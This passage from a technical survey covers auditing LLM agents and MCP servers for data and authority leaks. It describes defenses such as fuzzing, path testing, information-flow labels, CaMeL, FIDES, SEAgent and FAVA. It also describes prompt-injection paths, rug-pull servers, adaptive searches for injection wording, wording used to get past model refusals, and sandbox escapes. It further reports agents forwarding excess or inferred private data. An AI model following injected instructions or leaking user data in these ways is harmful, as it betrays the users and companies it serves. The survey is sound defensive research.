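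Static analyzers can also miss vulnerabilities in programming languages they can't analyze. *Auditing MCP Servers for Over-Privileged Tool Capabilities* (2026) tested one on nine deliberately vulnerable servers. The analyzer flagged both Python servers but none of the seven JavaScript servers, while running the servers in a sandbox detected all seven. An audit report should therefore list the files that the analyzer couldn't process, because readers may otherwise assume they are safe.

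### Descriptions that don't match the code

A label taken from a tool's description is wrong whenever the description is wrong. *Description-Code Inconsistency in Real-world MCP Servers* (Shi, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) used a language model to compare 19,200 tool descriptions with the code behind them and found a mismatch in 9.93 percent of the pairs. A small fraction of the 2,214 servers accounted for most of the mismatches.

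Some mismatches cause false alarms, and others hide leaks. If a tool is described as searching cloud storage but searches only local files, the auditor adds an edge that doesn't exist. If a tool is described as only searching local files but also uploads each query to a remote server, the auditor misses an outbound edge. Exaggerations like the first were especially common, so the share of tools with hidden leaks is probably smaller than the 9.93 percent.

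MCP-SEC's test runs covered only tools whose descriptions already looked risky, so they don't solve this problem. They would have skipped a tool with a harmless description and a hidden upload. Where the source code is available, the auditor should label tools from the code and use the descriptions only as a cross-check.

### Tools that change after approval

A correct label can become wrong when the server changes. *MCP-38* (2026), a catalog of threats to MCP systems, describes the *rug pull*, in which a server passes a security review and later changes its descriptions, code or network address. Ordinary updates can also add edges to the graph. *MCPEvol-Bench* (2026) lists new tools, replaced tools and new optional arguments among the common changes in 515 servers.

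*Registry Descriptions Go Stale Unevenly* (Bharti, 2026) followed the official MCP registry for 89 days. Within 30 days, 11.9 percent of server records changed in some way, as did 3.3 percent of the descriptions. The descriptions are short summaries of whole servers, not the tool lists that agents receive, so the 3.3 percent figure doesn't measure how often tools change.

An auditor who rechecked only the 5 percent of servers that had changed most often would have caught only about 20 percent of the already listed servers whose descriptions changed next. Bharti recommends storing a hash, a short fingerprint of the audited text, and repeating the audit whenever the hash changes, with a periodic check of the whole registry. For an agent, the hash should cover the full tool list, including every argument.

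A hash can't detect when a remote server's behavior changes but its description stays the same. *ProbeID* (2026) counted 7 tools whose behavior drifted over weeks, and found drift even where the pinned version had not changed. Only repeated tests or checks on each call can catch such changes.

### Servers that appear at run time

A static audit can't label a tool that the agent has not yet discovered. Even known servers can differ from their published code once deployed. *Exposed by Design* (2026) attributes these differences to mismatched versions, wrappers added at run time and the operator's own settings.

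The auditor can represent a future server as one tool with every label, like the Unknown behavior in the Serscis Access Modeller. In the earlier example, this increases the group sizes from 5, 8 and 4 tools to 6, 9 and 5, and the number of combinations from 160 to 270. It also gives every tool that reads private data a path for sending that data out, whatever the other tools do. A company that can't accept this result should have the framework refuse connections to servers outside an approved list. The audit then covers every server the agent can use, as long as the agent can't edit the list.

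### Paths that a model would never take

The remaining false alarms come from how the model selects tools. In the MCP-SEC study, the chain that never worked went from a tool for reading web pages to one for reading work plans, then to one for creating folders in a music collection. Zhao and colleagues suggest that the tools had too little in common for the model to combine them naturally. The graph contains the path, but an attacker might find it very hard to get an agent to follow it.

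Ten failures in ten attempts are still consistent with a success rate of up to 26 percent, at 95 percent confidence, and the attackers in that study did not tune their wording to the chain. A different model or a better pretext could change the result. The auditor should therefore move an implausible path down the list but keep it in the graph, because a static path is, as Shukla and colleagues put it, "only a candidate" until someone tests it.

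## Dynamic tests of suspected paths

A static analyzer can report a path that no attacker could use. In *Make Agent Defeat Agent*, Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) ran the analyzer LLMSmith on 20 open-source agents. Only 10 of the 342 paths it reported from user input to a dangerous operation were real vulnerabilities. The false alarms had three main causes: the user could not control the value that reached the operation, the analyzer had connected functions that never call each other, or the developers had added a check that the analyzer did not recognize.

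An auditor can test whether a path is real by running the agent in a sandbox, an isolated copy of the system with fake data, and trying to make it follow the path.

### How a test confirms a path

In the invoice assistant, an outsider's email might cause the orchestrator to send a contract out of the company. An auditor could test this path in four steps:

1. *Choose the path.* It runs from the outsider through the inbox and the reader to the orchestrator, which can call both `read_contracts` and `send_mail`.
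2. *Build a task that leads along it.* The auditor stores a fake contract containing a unique marker, puts a test email in the inbox, and asks the assistant for its usual summary of the week's invoices. The email has to fit that job, or the agent may never open it.
3. *Run the task with the defenses on.* Approval requests, filters and permission checks stay as they are in production.
4. *Look for a concrete effect.* A fake mail server records every outgoing message. The test confirms a leak if the marker arrives at an outside address, whatever the agent says it did.

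Each run should start from a clean copy, because a note the agent saved in one run could influence the next. TrustProbe, which Wang and colleagues used to test skills, starts a fresh agent session for every test. The auditor should also repeat the task with a harmless email. If the marker still escapes in these runs, the test email may not be the cause. MCP-FSD adds a run with the intended boundary enforced, to show that the boundary stops the leak.

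Where possible, auditors should use ordinary code to determine whether a leak occurred. *ToFu* (2026) describes a system that tests individual tools with generated inputs. A language model helps match each argument with suitable checks, but the checks determine whether the tool accepted an input it should have rejected.

### AgentFuzz

Writing a test by hand for every path takes too long, so researchers have automated the work. *Fuzzing* means running a program many times on generated inputs and adjusting the inputs according to what happened. Liu and colleagues built AgentFuzz to do this for agents that take requests through a web service:

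1. AgentFuzz finds the places where the agent's code performs a dangerous operation, such as running code or querying a database, and the functions that lead there.
2. A language model reads the names of those functions and writes an ordinary request that should require them.
3. AgentFuzz sends the request and measures how close the run came to the operation.
4. It then revises the request. If the agent chose the wrong tool, AgentFuzz changes what the request asks for. If the right tool ran but a condition in its code blocked the way, a solver finds a value that satisfies the condition.
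5. Once a request reaches the operation, AgentFuzz inserts a harmless test value and checks whether it arrives intact.

The 20 agents contained 828 such places. AgentFuzz reported 34 vulnerabilities, and the researchers confirmed all of them by hand. Model fees came to at most about $7 per agent.

A model may pass on a harmless value but refuse a harmful one, so Liu and colleagues also tried harmful values. All 34 vulnerabilities remained exploitable, although 14 required extra wording to get past the model's instructions or refusals, and 5 required escaping a code sandbox. The agents ran on GPT-4o, and a current model might refuse more often.

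AgentFuzz's reported detection rate of 97 percent is probably too high, because it counts only the 35 vulnerabilities that AgentFuzz or LLMSmith found and excludes any that both missed. The researchers also reviewed 83 randomly chosen places that AgentFuzz had not flagged and found one real vulnerability, in which the agent stores an attacker's text and uses it only in a later interaction. At that rate, the nearly 800 unflagged places would contain about ten vulnerabilities, and AgentFuzz would have found 34 of 44 (77 percent), though one case is too few for a good estimate.

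### AgentLens

AgentFuzz tries to trigger each vulnerability with a single prompt. Lv, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *AGENTLENS*, test paths that may take several steps. Their system first draws a graph of the agent's components, with edges for calls and data flows. It then attaches two kinds of information:

- *Weaknesses* come from public vulnerability databases and from a scan of the agent's code by Claude Code.
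- *Guardrails*, such as input filters and approval requests, become constraints that a test has to satisfy or get around.

AgentLens searches this graph for paths from places where untrusted text can enter to dangerous operations. It drops any path that lies entirely within another, and keeps only one of any group of paths that share the same start, end and weaknesses. For each remaining path, a language model writes a test and a realistic conversation of up to five turns that delivers it. The researchers decided in advance what would count as a violation, and security experts reviewed the results.

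They audited five widely used coding agents:

| Agent | Paths tested | Vulnerabilities confirmed | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aider | 19 | 8 | 42% |
| MetaGPT | 12 | 6 | 50% |
| Goose | 12 | 12 | 100% |
| Cline | 16 | 8 | 50% |
| Roo-Code | 11 | 10 | 91% |
| Total | 70 | 44 | 63% |

The 63 percent is the number of confirmed vulnerabilities divided by the number of paths left after filtering. It helps an auditor estimate how often testing a path will confirm a vulnerability, but it depends heavily on the filter. If AgentLens had kept three near-identical copies of each path that worked, the ratio would have been 132 of 158 (84 percent), with no additional vulnerabilities found.

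The figure also doesn't show how many of the agents' vulnerabilities AgentLens found, because nobody knows the total. The other 26 paths may still be unsafe, since a better test or a sixth turn might have worked. An attacker's chance of succeeding with a single try of one of the 44 attacks would have to be estimated from repeated runs of that attack, not from the 63 percent figure.

The researchers separately tested AgentLens on 20 publicly known vulnerabilities in one version of OpenClaw. It found 15 and missed five. Information about the vulnerabilities may have been in the underlying model's training data, but the model alone found at most two in any of three attempts. All 20 had clear consequences and were reproducible on Linux, so AgentLens might do worse on subtler faults.

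Some confirmed vulnerabilities are not authority leaks, so the auditor has to check who supplies the input before adding a finding to the list of leaks. Twelve of the 44 confirmed vulnerabilities have entries in CVE, the public catalog of software vulnerabilities. In eight of these, the harmful content comes from something an attacker controls, such as a project's documentation or an MCP server's reply. In two others, it comes from the user's own request. One of these two lets a MetaGPT user read files outside the project folder. This is a leak if MetaGPT runs on a shared server, but a user who runs it on their own computer can usually open those files anyway.

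Lv and colleagues also ran two earlier tools on Aider and on Langflow, a program for building agents. The table gives the number of vulnerabilities that manual review confirmed.

| Target | AgentLens | AgentFuzz | Agent Audit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Langflow | 11 | 3 | 0 |
| Aider | 8 | 0 | 3 |

In Aider, AgentFuzz found 171 chains of calls leading to dangerous operations. After the researchers excluded irrelevant chains, AgentFuzz produced 30 test messages, none of which reached its target. Agent Audit, which only reads code and settings, reported dummy keys in Langflow's test files as exposed credentials.

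AgentLens did better on both targets, but its own developers ran the comparison, and it covered only two programs. AgentFuzz was also designed for agents with a web service, whereas Aider runs from the command line. The comparison gives only totals, so it doesn't show whether the tools found the same vulnerabilities. An auditor might still gain from running more than one.

The results also vary between runs. When the researchers regenerated the tests five times from the same Aider graph, AgentLens confirmed seven vulnerabilities in four runs and eight in the other. An auditor should repeat the test generation before treating an unconfirmed path as a low priority.

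### AgentRaft and leaks without an attacker

An agent can also disclose too much while carrying out its user's request. *AgentRaft* (Lin, Wu and colleagues, 2026) looks for this kind of leak. In the paper's example, a user asks an agent to take the payment date from a transaction log and email it to an auditor. The agent reads the whole record and emails all of it, including the card number and security code.

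They define the over-exposed data as a set:

`D_OE = (D_trans \ (D_nec ∪ D_int)) ∩ D_total`

`D_total` is everything the agent retrieved, and `D_trans` is everything it sent. `D_int` is what the user meant to send, and `D_nec` is what the task needs. The sign `\` removes one set from another, `∪` combines two sets, and `∩` keeps only what both contain. Suppose the record has four fields and the agent adds a greeting:

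- `D_total` = {date, amount, card number, security code}
- `D_trans` = {greeting, date, amount, card number, security code}
- `D_int` = {date}
- `D_nec` = {date}

Removing the date from `D_trans` leaves the greeting, the amount, the card number and the security code. The greeting did not come from the record, so the last step removes it, leaving `D_OE` = {amount, card number, security code}. If the recipient needed the amount to identify the payment, the amount would belong in `D_nec` and would not count as over-exposed. The result depends on a judgment about what the task requires.

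AgentRaft builds a graph of which tools can pass data to which others, first by comparing their data types and then by asking a language model whether each connection makes sense. It then finds paths in the graph from tools that read user data to tools that send data out. For each path, it writes five requests that mention only the intended fields, runs them, and tracks which other fields are sent out.

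Of 608 chains, 347 (57 percent) exposed excess data. Only 38 percent of individual requests did so, because a chain can count as affected without leaking on all five of its requests. The 57 percent figure therefore doesn't measure how likely an ordinary request is to leak, and testing more requests per chain might raise it.

In a test of speed, AgentRaft found 69 percent of the affected chains in one office scenario after 50 requests, and about 99 percent (93 of 94) after 150. Requests that a model wrote without the graph found only about 20 percent after 300. The graph clearly helps, but the 94 chains appear to be the ones that AgentRaft flagged in the main experiment. If so, the 99 percent measures how quickly it finds its own results again, not what share of all leaks it detects. The 69 percent is also odd, because it means that 50 requests exposed about 65 chains, although AgentRaft writes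 each request for a single chain. Some requests must have exposed more than one.

#### The simulated environment

Lin and colleagues collected 6,675 real tools from a public directory, but used them mainly to choose four common kinds of work. They built one agent for each kind in AgentDojo, an open-source environment for testing agents. The four agents had 121 functions in total, and a language model generated the users' data.

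This setup gave the researchers a record of every tool call, which they could not get from commercial agents. The results are good evidence that a capable model (GPT-5.1 in these tests) often forwards more than the user asked for. They can't show how often deployed agents do so, because the rate depends on what the records contain and what people ask. A company could get a more relevant figure by running the same test on a copy of its own agent, with fake records in the format of its real ones.

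#### The vote of models

Three language models vote on whether each transmitted field was necessary. On a sample from the office scenario, the vote scored 98 percent on the F-measure, the accuracy score introduced for the Android tools, while each model alone scored about 84 percent. The sample included only requests that AgentRaft had flagged, so these scores don't account for leaking requests that the vote missed completely.

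Voting alone can't explain the improvement. Of the 94 necessary fields in the sample, the three models wrongly flagged 32, 38 and 42, making 112 errors in all. A majority vote avoids a false alarm only when at most one model is wrong about a field. Even with the most favorable spread of errors, a vote over those answers would have produced at least 9 false alarms, but the researchers report 4. The models must have answered differently when they voted, perhaps because they had different instructions.

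An auditor can avoid much of this uncertainty by listing in advance which fields each recipient may receive. Ordinary code can then check each outgoing message against the list. A model's judgment is still useful for paraphrased data and for tasks that the list doesn't cover.

#### Inferred facts

The formula also misses facts that the agent infers. *Agent Tools Orchestration Leaks More* (Qiao, Liu and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of an agent preparing an expense report. The agent reads a restaurant charge, a lunch appointment, a contact card for a competitor's recruiter, and a web search about non-compete agreements. It concludes that the user may be looking for another job and includes this in a report to the user's manager. No tool returned that conclusion, so it is not in `D_total`.

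Six models disclosed such conclusions in 89 percent of 1,000 constructed cases. The researchers designed every case to make the inference possible, so the figure does not estimate how often this happens in practice. A test must specify the forbidden conclusion in advance and look for it in the agent's answer, because no single field contains it.

### Static and dynamic results on the same servers

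Few studies run both static and dynamic analysis on the same targets. *Auditing MCP Servers for Over-Privileged Tool Capabilities*, from March 2026, did so on the nine deliberately vulnerable servers mentioned under static audits. Its static analyzer searches code and tool descriptions for patterns that suggest risky operations. Its dynamic analyzer runs each server in a container, sends it test inputs, and records the commands, files and network connections the server uses.

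| Servers | Flagged by static analysis | Flagged by dynamic analysis |
|---|---|---|
| 2 in Python | 2 | 2 |
| 7 in JavaScript | 0 | 7 |

The static analyzer did not support JavaScript, so its misses don't show that these faults can't be found in source code. An analyzer that supported the language might have caught several of them. The dynamic analyzer had an advantage because it observes what a program does when it runs, whatever language the program is written in.

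In the dynamic test, "nine of nine detected" means only that the analyzer detected risky behavior in all nine servers. Five of the JavaScript servers received the same risk score, 60.7 out of 100, although their faults were quite different, such as a misleading name in one and outdated packages in another. The analyzer probably responded to behavior that all five shared, not to the individual faults. The researchers tested no harmless servers, so nobody knows whether an ordinary JavaScript server would also score about 60.

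### Servers on the public internet

Laboratory servers can differ from the ones people run. For *Exposed by Design*, the security researcher Nicolás Padilla searched eleven public sources in July 2026 and confirmed 640 MCP servers that anyone could reach over the internet. Padilla's software tested 414 of them by sending unusual inputs and comparing the responses with normal ones. After manual checks, 68 vulnerabilities remained. One search tool inserted the caller's text directly into a database query, and a test input made it return far more data than a normal search.

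Of the 414 servers, 380 (92 percent) did not use OAuth, a standard way to grant limited access to an account. Some of these used fixed tokens or keys instead, so not all 380 were open to everyone. Only one scan counted servers whose tools required no credential at all, and it found 106 of 464 (23 percent).

Some of the evidence for individual faults is indirect. When Padilla gave one tool the address of an internal cloud service that can hold credentials, the reply took 11.9 seconds instead of 0.3. The delay suggests that the server tried to connect, but it doesn't prove that the server could read the credentials, because a failed connection could cause a similar delay. Padilla deliberately retrieved no data from the service. An auditor testing the company's own server could put a fake credential at that address and check whether the tool returns it.

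One person did the manual checks, and the software's error rates are unknown. The servers also change quickly. Of the 464 in one scan, 193 (42 percent) were unreachable three days later, so a finding or a clean result may soon be out of date. Because Padilla called the tools directly, the tests show what a server will do when called, but not whether a stranger's email could make an agent call the tool.

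### What a clean result means

Since an agent's behavior varies between runs, a clean result can only put an upper bound on how often a path leaks. The bounds in earlier sections come from a short calculation. Suppose each run leaks with probability *p*, independently of the others. The chance of seeing no leak in *n* runs is (1 − *p*)^*n*. The 95 percent upper bound is the value of *p* at which this chance falls to 5 percent:

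`(1 − p)^n = 0.05`

`p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n`

The 3 comes from the natural logarithm of 0.05, which is about −3. If the true rate were above the bound, the auditor would have had less than a 5 percent chance of seeing no leaks.

| Runs without a leak | 3/n | Exact upper bound |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 30% | 26% |
| 30 | 10% | 9.5% |
| 300 | 1% | 1.0% |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | 0.1% |

Rare failures take many tests to detect. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (2026) considers a model that gives a harmful answer once in 1,000 prompts. A test suite of 313 prompts would miss the failure 73 percent of the time. Reducing that chance below 5 percent takes about 3,000 prompts.

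#### Which runs count

The bound assumes independent runs, but test reports often give a different kind of number. *Limits of Statistical Assurance for Embodied and Agentic AI under Adaptive Adversaries* (2026) compares published results from AI companies. An OpenAI figure comes from repeated runs of one task, while an Anthropic figure counts tasks, each with up to 30 attempts. Neither count can be used directly as *n*, and readers can't interpret a reported rate of "0%" without the number of runs.

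The same problem arises with the invoice assistant. If an auditor runs 30 test emails ten times each without a leak, the 300 runs cover only 30 different emails. The upper bound on the share of similar emails that could cause a leak is therefore about 10 percent, not 1 percent.

A run may also fail to test the path. If the reader never opened the test email in 100 of 300 runs, only 200 runs test the assistant's response, and the bound on leaks after reading rises from 1 to 1.5 percent. In the AgentRaft experiment, about 6 percent of requests did not make the agent follow the intended chain.

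*SSCBench* (He, Dong and colleagues, 2026) found a similar problem in reliability tests that gave agents false tool results to see whether they relied on them. In 44 runs, an agent relied on the false result and also received evidence against it at some point. But in 27 of these, the evidence arrived only after the agent had first used the false result, so those runs can't show that the agent ignored a timely correction. For a leak test, the auditor should likewise check the log to confirm that the agent read the test email before it chose the calls under examination.

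#### Attackers who adapt

The 3/*n* bound applies to attacks chosen in the same way as those in the test, but a real attacker can try many wordings and keep the best. *AgentFuzzer* (Wang, Siu and colleagues, 2025), which is unrelated to AgentFuzz, automates this search for indirect prompt injections without needing access to the agent's internals.

Suppose one wording in 1,000 always makes the invoice assistant send out a contract, and the others never do. An auditor who tries 300 random wordings has a 74 percent chance of finding no leak, and would then report an upper bound of 1 percent on the leak rate. An attacker with a copy of the assistant can try 3,000 wordings in private, with a 95 percent chance of finding one that works. Every email the attacker then sends with that wording will cause a leak.

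The auditor can make the test harder by letting an attacking program revise its emails after each failure. This is worth doing because the program may find wording that works before a real attacker does. But if the program fails, the auditor can't convert its attempts into a bound on what a more patient attacker would achieve, because they are not independent samples.

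## Tracking information flow and checking calls at run time

An auditor can't try every email that an attacker might write, so the audit has to continue while the agent works. Software around the agent records each message, tool result and tool call in an authority graph as it happens. Before the agent's next action takes effect, ordinary code checks what led to it and allows or blocks it.

A run-time graph contains only what has happened so far, whereas a static graph contains every path the agent could take. Checks on a run-time graph therefore raise no alarms about paths the agent never took. Suppose a stranger's email asks the invoice assistant for a payment. When the finance subagent proposes a call to `pay`, the code can follow the graph from that call back to the stranger's email before any money moves. ScopeGate checks only whether the values in a call are on an approved list. However,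 a genuine supplier's invoice produces the same path in the run-time graph, and a check that blocked both would leave the company unable to pay anyone.

### Integrity and confidentiality labels

Most run-time systems label data and propagate the labels along the edges of the graph. An *integrity* label records whether an outsider could have influenced the data, and a *confidentiality* label records who may receive it. In the simplest version, each label takes one of two values.

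| Data | Integrity | Confidentiality |
|---|---|---|
| the user's request | trusted | public |
| a stranger's email | untrusted | public |
| a contract | trusted | secret |
| a summary of the email and the contract | untrusted | secret |

When an agent combines data, the result takes the more restrictive value of each label. The summary in the last row is untrusted because of the email and secret because of the contract. If a company required trusted data for `pay` and public data for any email to an outsider, the summary would fail both checks.

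*Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (Costa, Köpf and colleagues, 2025) describes FIDES, an agent planner from Microsoft that labels messages, tool results and the arguments of each call, and uses these labels to check calls. One policy allows a call with real consequences only if trusted data led to it, and another allows data to leave only if every recipient may read it. The second policy alone would not stop an injected email from triggering a message, but it would keep data the recipients may not read out of that message.

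Labels can also list people. If Ann, Bob and Cy may read one document, and Bob, Cy and Di may read another, then only Bob and Cy may read a text based on both. An integrity label lists everyone who could have written the data, so the label on a combined text lists everyone who could have written any of its parts.

### Two models in CaMeL and FIDES

TaintDroid could follow a phone's serial number through an app because each instruction in a program has known inputs. A language model generates every word from its whole context, and there is no precise way to tell which parts it used. The safe assumption is that it used all of them, so once a stranger's email enters the context, every later tool call counts as untrusted, even those unrelated to the email.

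CaMeL, which Edoardo Debenedetti and colleagues introduced in 2025, avoids this by using two models. *Open Challenges in Multi-Agent Security* (2025) describes how it works:

1. A privileged model reads the user's request and writes a plan. It never reads untrusted data.
2. A quarantined model, which has no tools, processes the untrusted data. It might extract the amount from an invoice, for example.
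3. An interpreter runs the plan, tracks where each value came from, and checks the policy before each tool call.

An injected email can change a value in the plan but can't add a step to it. The plans are written in a restricted form of Python, and *Operationalizing CaMeL* (2025) argues that even this subset is too hard to analyze to give strong guarantees about information flow. It recommends a simpler language designed for security.

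FIDES plans one step at a time and hides a tool result from the planner only if the result would make the context's labels more restrictive. In that case, it stores the result and gives the planner only a variable name. Suppose a user asks for three emails to be summarized and the summary sent to a manager. The planner requests the emails and receives a variable name for them. It passes that name to an isolated model, which writes the summary, and then passes the summary's name to the mail tool. The emails influence the text of the message, but the decision to send it and the choice of recipient come from the user's request alone.

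Some tasks require the planner to know what an email says. FIDES can then query the isolated model for an answer in a fixed form, such as yes or no, and a policy may accept that answer because it carries only one bit of outside influence. But one bit can be enough to cause harm. If the assistant pays an invoice whenever the isolated model answers that it is genuine, an attacker can get a fake invoice paid by making the model answer yes.

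With suitable policies, FIDES stopped every injection attack in AgentDojo, the test environment that AgentRaft also used. Under the same kind of policy enforcement, it completed on average 8 percent more tasks than a basic planner when both used GPT-4o, and 16 percent more when both used the reasoning model o1. When the researchers turned the policies off, attacks also worked against FIDES. The policy checks therefore provide the protection, and hiding data lets the agent complete more tasks under those checks.

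Neither design covers every leak. FIDES does not track what an observer could infer from the agent's choice of tools. If an agent emails a supplier only when a contract contains a penalty clause, the supplier can learn about the clause just from receiving the email. Costa and colleagues argue that preventing all such inferences would essentially mean forbidding any publicly visible action after the agent reads a secret.

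Ji and colleagues showed that an attacker can exploit CaMeL without changing its fixed plan. In their example, a homeowner asks an agent to let their daughter in, using the ID in a recent message. CaMeL correctly plans to read the message and then grant access, but the attacker's text in the message replaces the daughter's ID with the attacker's, so the agent lets the attacker in. A stricter policy could reject any ID that comes from a message, but it would also reject the homeowner's genuine request.

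### Labels that spread too far

Labels can accumulate until a system blocks much of its own useful work, a problem known as *label creep*. Gregory, Domico and colleagues simulated this in *The Limits of Information-Flow Control Enforcement for Agentic Systems* (2026), without using a language model. They generated thousands of random tasks, spread the tool calls among several agents, and marked some calls as sensitive. An agent that received sensitive data kept the label for the rest of the task and passed it on with everything it sent. They then measured the share of tool calls that carried the label.

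Labels spread least when agents could send data directly to the agents that needed it, because any agent in between would also pick up the label. With five working agents and four sensitive calls per task, routing all messages through a central orchestrator raised the share of labeled calls by about 5 percentage points compared with direct links. Assigning the sensitive calls to a few dedicated agents also reduced the spread. But the number of links to monitor can grow with the square of the number of agents, and no arrangement stopped the spread completely.

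A useful system therefore needs some way to remove labels. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026) describes two established exceptions. *Declassification* permits a specified release of secret data, and *endorsement* lets a system treat chosen untrusted data as trusted for a defined purpose. In the invoice assistant, code could endorse an invoice number after finding it in the company's own purchase records, but the email would still be untrusted.

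Another approach is to estimate which inputs the model actually used and keep only their labels. *Sightline* (2026) reports that this removed half of the label creep for a small open model, with misses in 3.9 percent of episodes. None of 34 attack calls got past an integrity check that relied on these labels, but that result is also consistent with a failure rate of about 8 percent. An attacker who knew the method could also look for wording that influences the model without being detected.

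Someone also has to assign the first labels. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026) points out that some designs rely on users to know which tools and agents to trust. Others treat anything unlabeled as untrusted, which saves work but can block legitimate actions without anyone noticing.

### SEAgent

SEAgent, which Ji and colleagues presented in January 2026, labels tools, agents and databases instead of individual pieces of data. Its graph starts with an edge from the user to the first agent. Each tool call adds a node, and each result adds an edge back to the agent that made the call. A message between agents adds an edge from sender to receiver.

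| Item | Attributes |
|---|---|
| Tool | acts on local data, an outside service or the physical world; reads, writes or executes; low, moderate or high sensitivity; returns trusted or unfiltered content; returns general or personal data |
| Agent | trusted or unfiltered |
| Database | trusted or unfiltered; general or personal |

Each rule describes a path and the attributes of the items on it. For example, one rule denies any write or execute call of moderate or high sensitivity if it follows from a tool that returns unfiltered outside content. A rule can also leave the decision to the user. If no rule matches, the call goes ahead, so SEAgent protects only against paths that the rule writers anticipated.

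The rules come from a list of five routes by which an attacker can make an agent exceed its task:

- a malicious user's request
- a tool result with hidden instructions
- a poisoned entry in a database that the agent searches
- a message that manipulates another agent
- a direct tool call by an untrusted agent

SEAgent handles the first route by keeping users' contexts separate, and the other four with rules. It also clears the graph and the agents' contexts after each request, because otherwise a web search in the morning could block a harmless action in the afternoon. If a later request needs earlier information, SEAgent restores the relevant entries and their edges.

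No attack succeeded against SEAgent on the benchmarks InjecAgent and AgentDojo, while 39 percent of the AgentDojo attacks worked on an unprotected agent. These benchmarks cover hidden instructions in tool results, and an extended version of InjecAgent covers poisoned databases. A case study is the only evidence that SEAgent protects the two routes between agents. On harmless tasks from another benchmark, SEAgent raised two false alarms, both in tasks with three or more tools (5 percent of that group). The multi-agent test ran with the rules turned off, so there are no false-alarm figures for such systems.

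The results depend on correct labels. A language model proposed the labels and people checked them. Ji and colleagues also assume that every tool comes from a trusted developer, but a faulty tool can do more than its label describes. The label for `git_add`, for example, would have described a local operation on a project, although the faulty tool could also copy a private key from elsewhere on the disk.

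Both false alarms involved a tool that reads Wikipedia. The researchers suggest labeling this tool as trusted, which would stop the alarms but could also let injected instructions through, because anyone can edit Wikipedia. Similarly, if the invoice assistant's inbox is labeled correctly, the rule against unfiltered content denies every payment that follows from an email, including payments the company owes.

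### FAVA

*FAVA* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) uses the same kind of solver that Amazon's Zelkova applies to cloud policies. A language model first converts the task's text and the record of events into a structured list of data, actions and conditions. Ordinary code then turns the list into a graph. The solver checks this graph against the policy before each action with an outside effect.

One rule says that no node may both carry secret data and have the right to send data over the network:

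`for every node v: NOT (H[v, secret] AND A[v, net:send])`

Here `H[v, secret]` is true if the label "secret" has reached node *v*, and `A[v, net:send]` is true if *v* has permission to send. Suppose the orchestrator reads a contract and then proposes an email to an outsider. The label passes from the contract through the orchestrator to the email call, which needs permission to send. Both conditions would then be true at the email call, violating the rule.

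If some set of permissions lets the action run without breaking a rule, the solver returns that set. Otherwise it returns a counterexample with the node, the label, the forbidden right and the path the label took. A reviewer can use the path to check whether the block was justified. Data loses a label only if it passes through a transformation that the policy trusts, such as a redaction function, so a model's summary of the data keeps the label.

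Rules can also depend on the order of events, for example by allowing a code change only after the tests have passed. The researchers examined instruction files for coding agents in active public projects and found such rules in 90 percent of them.

FAVA made the right decision in 90.5 percent of 801 test cases. That figure doesn't show a serious weakness, because FAVA was supposed to block most of the cases. The table compares FAVA with a program that blocks everything.

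| Test set | Correct blocks | Harmless cases blocked | FAVA's score | Score for blocking everything |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OctoBench | 196 of 201 | 15 of 16 | 90.8% | 92.6% |
| OpenAgentSafety | 301 of 303 | 54 of 56 | 84.4% | 84.4% |
| ActPlane, public cases | 20 of 20 | 0 of 15 | 100% | 57.1% |
| ActPlane, traces | 114 of 114 | 0 of 76 | 100% | 60.0% |
| All | 631 of 638 | 69 of 163 | 90.5% | 79.7% |

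On the first two sets, FAVA blocked 69 of 72 harmless tasks and did no better than the program that blocks everything. It made no errors on the other two, but the benchmark supplied the evidence of each violation in the larger one. That set therefore tests whether FAVA applies its rules correctly, not whether it can find the facts they depend on.

Most of the errors came from the steps around the solver. In one case, an agent quoted a user's offensive remark in an apology, and the language model labeled the quotation as newly written harmful content. FAVA also blocks a task when the solver finds no violation but the task still seems sensitive or ambiguous. The solver was fast, with a median time of less than a millisecond per check. A company that wrote its own labels and rules might get much better results, but the experiment did not test this.

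### Plans drawn from the user's request

A check can also start from the user's request. Shavit (2026), in *Least-Privilege Auditing of Agent Tool Calls with Intent Graphs and Reasoning-Guided Escalation*, has a language model write a plan before the agent reads any tool output. The plan lists the tools the request should need, any argument values the request determines, and the order of steps where it matters. Ordinary code then compares each call with the plan in about six microseconds.

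In one test, a user asks for the names and email addresses of the other people invited to a networking event. The plan includes only calendar and contact lookups. The event's description contains a hidden instruction to email an attacker, but `send_email` is not in the plan, so the code blocks the call. The instruction can't change the plan because the model wrote it before any lookup ran.

Shavit applied the check to recorded AgentDojo runs of an older agent. Each row of the table adds checks to those in the row above.

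| Check | Attacks that succeed | Harmless tasks with a flagged call |
|---|---|---|
| None | 45.7% | |
| List of allowed tools | 10.2% | 16.2% |
| Limits on arguments | 5.5% | 32.9% |
| Order of steps and remaining checks | 3.3% | 40.4% |

The list of tools provided most of the protection. The later checks stopped a few more attacks but flagged many more harmless tasks, often because the agent acted in an order the plan did not include.

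Many of the false alarms involved tools that only look up the user's own data. Exempting these tools is reasonable if a later check covers every step that writes or sends something. With this exemption and without the rules on order, the audit blocked 8.8 percent of harmless tasks and flagged 25.4 percent, while 4.3 percent of attacks reached a harmful step. The exemption can't cover a tool that fetches web pages, because the URL can carry data out.

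A second model, called the guardian, can review flagged calls. It receives the request, the plan and the earlier calls, but no tool outputs, so instructions hidden in those outputs can reach it only if the agent copies them into an argument. With the exemption, the guardian cleared about a quarter of the harmless calls that remained flagged and none of the more than 220 harmful ones. Shavit did not test attacks designed to fool the guardian.

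Because the runs were recordings, the results assume that a blocked agent would not try another route. They also come from an agent that was easy to attack. In a small live trial with GPT-5.2, none of 20 attacks worked even without the audit, so the audit had nothing to prevent. Shavit does not claim to beat AgentDojo's own tool filter, in which a model picks the relevant tools before the agent starts. That filter let through 6.5 percent of attacks on the older agent without reducing the number of harmless tasks the agent completed.

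This method can miss a leak when the attack uses a tool that the task needs. If a user asks the invoice assistant to pay this week's invoices, `pay` belongs in the plan, but the request doesn't name the accounts, so a stranger's invoice would pass the check. In Shavit's tests, 61 percent of plan steps placed no limit on arguments.

### Conflux and the rights of everyone involved

Conflux connects each action with the people whose information led to it. Buckley and Schroeder de Witt (2026), in *Conflux*, propose that an action may proceed only if every person or agent that influenced it has permission for that action:

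`allow(a) only if P(u, a) is true for every u in DC(a)`

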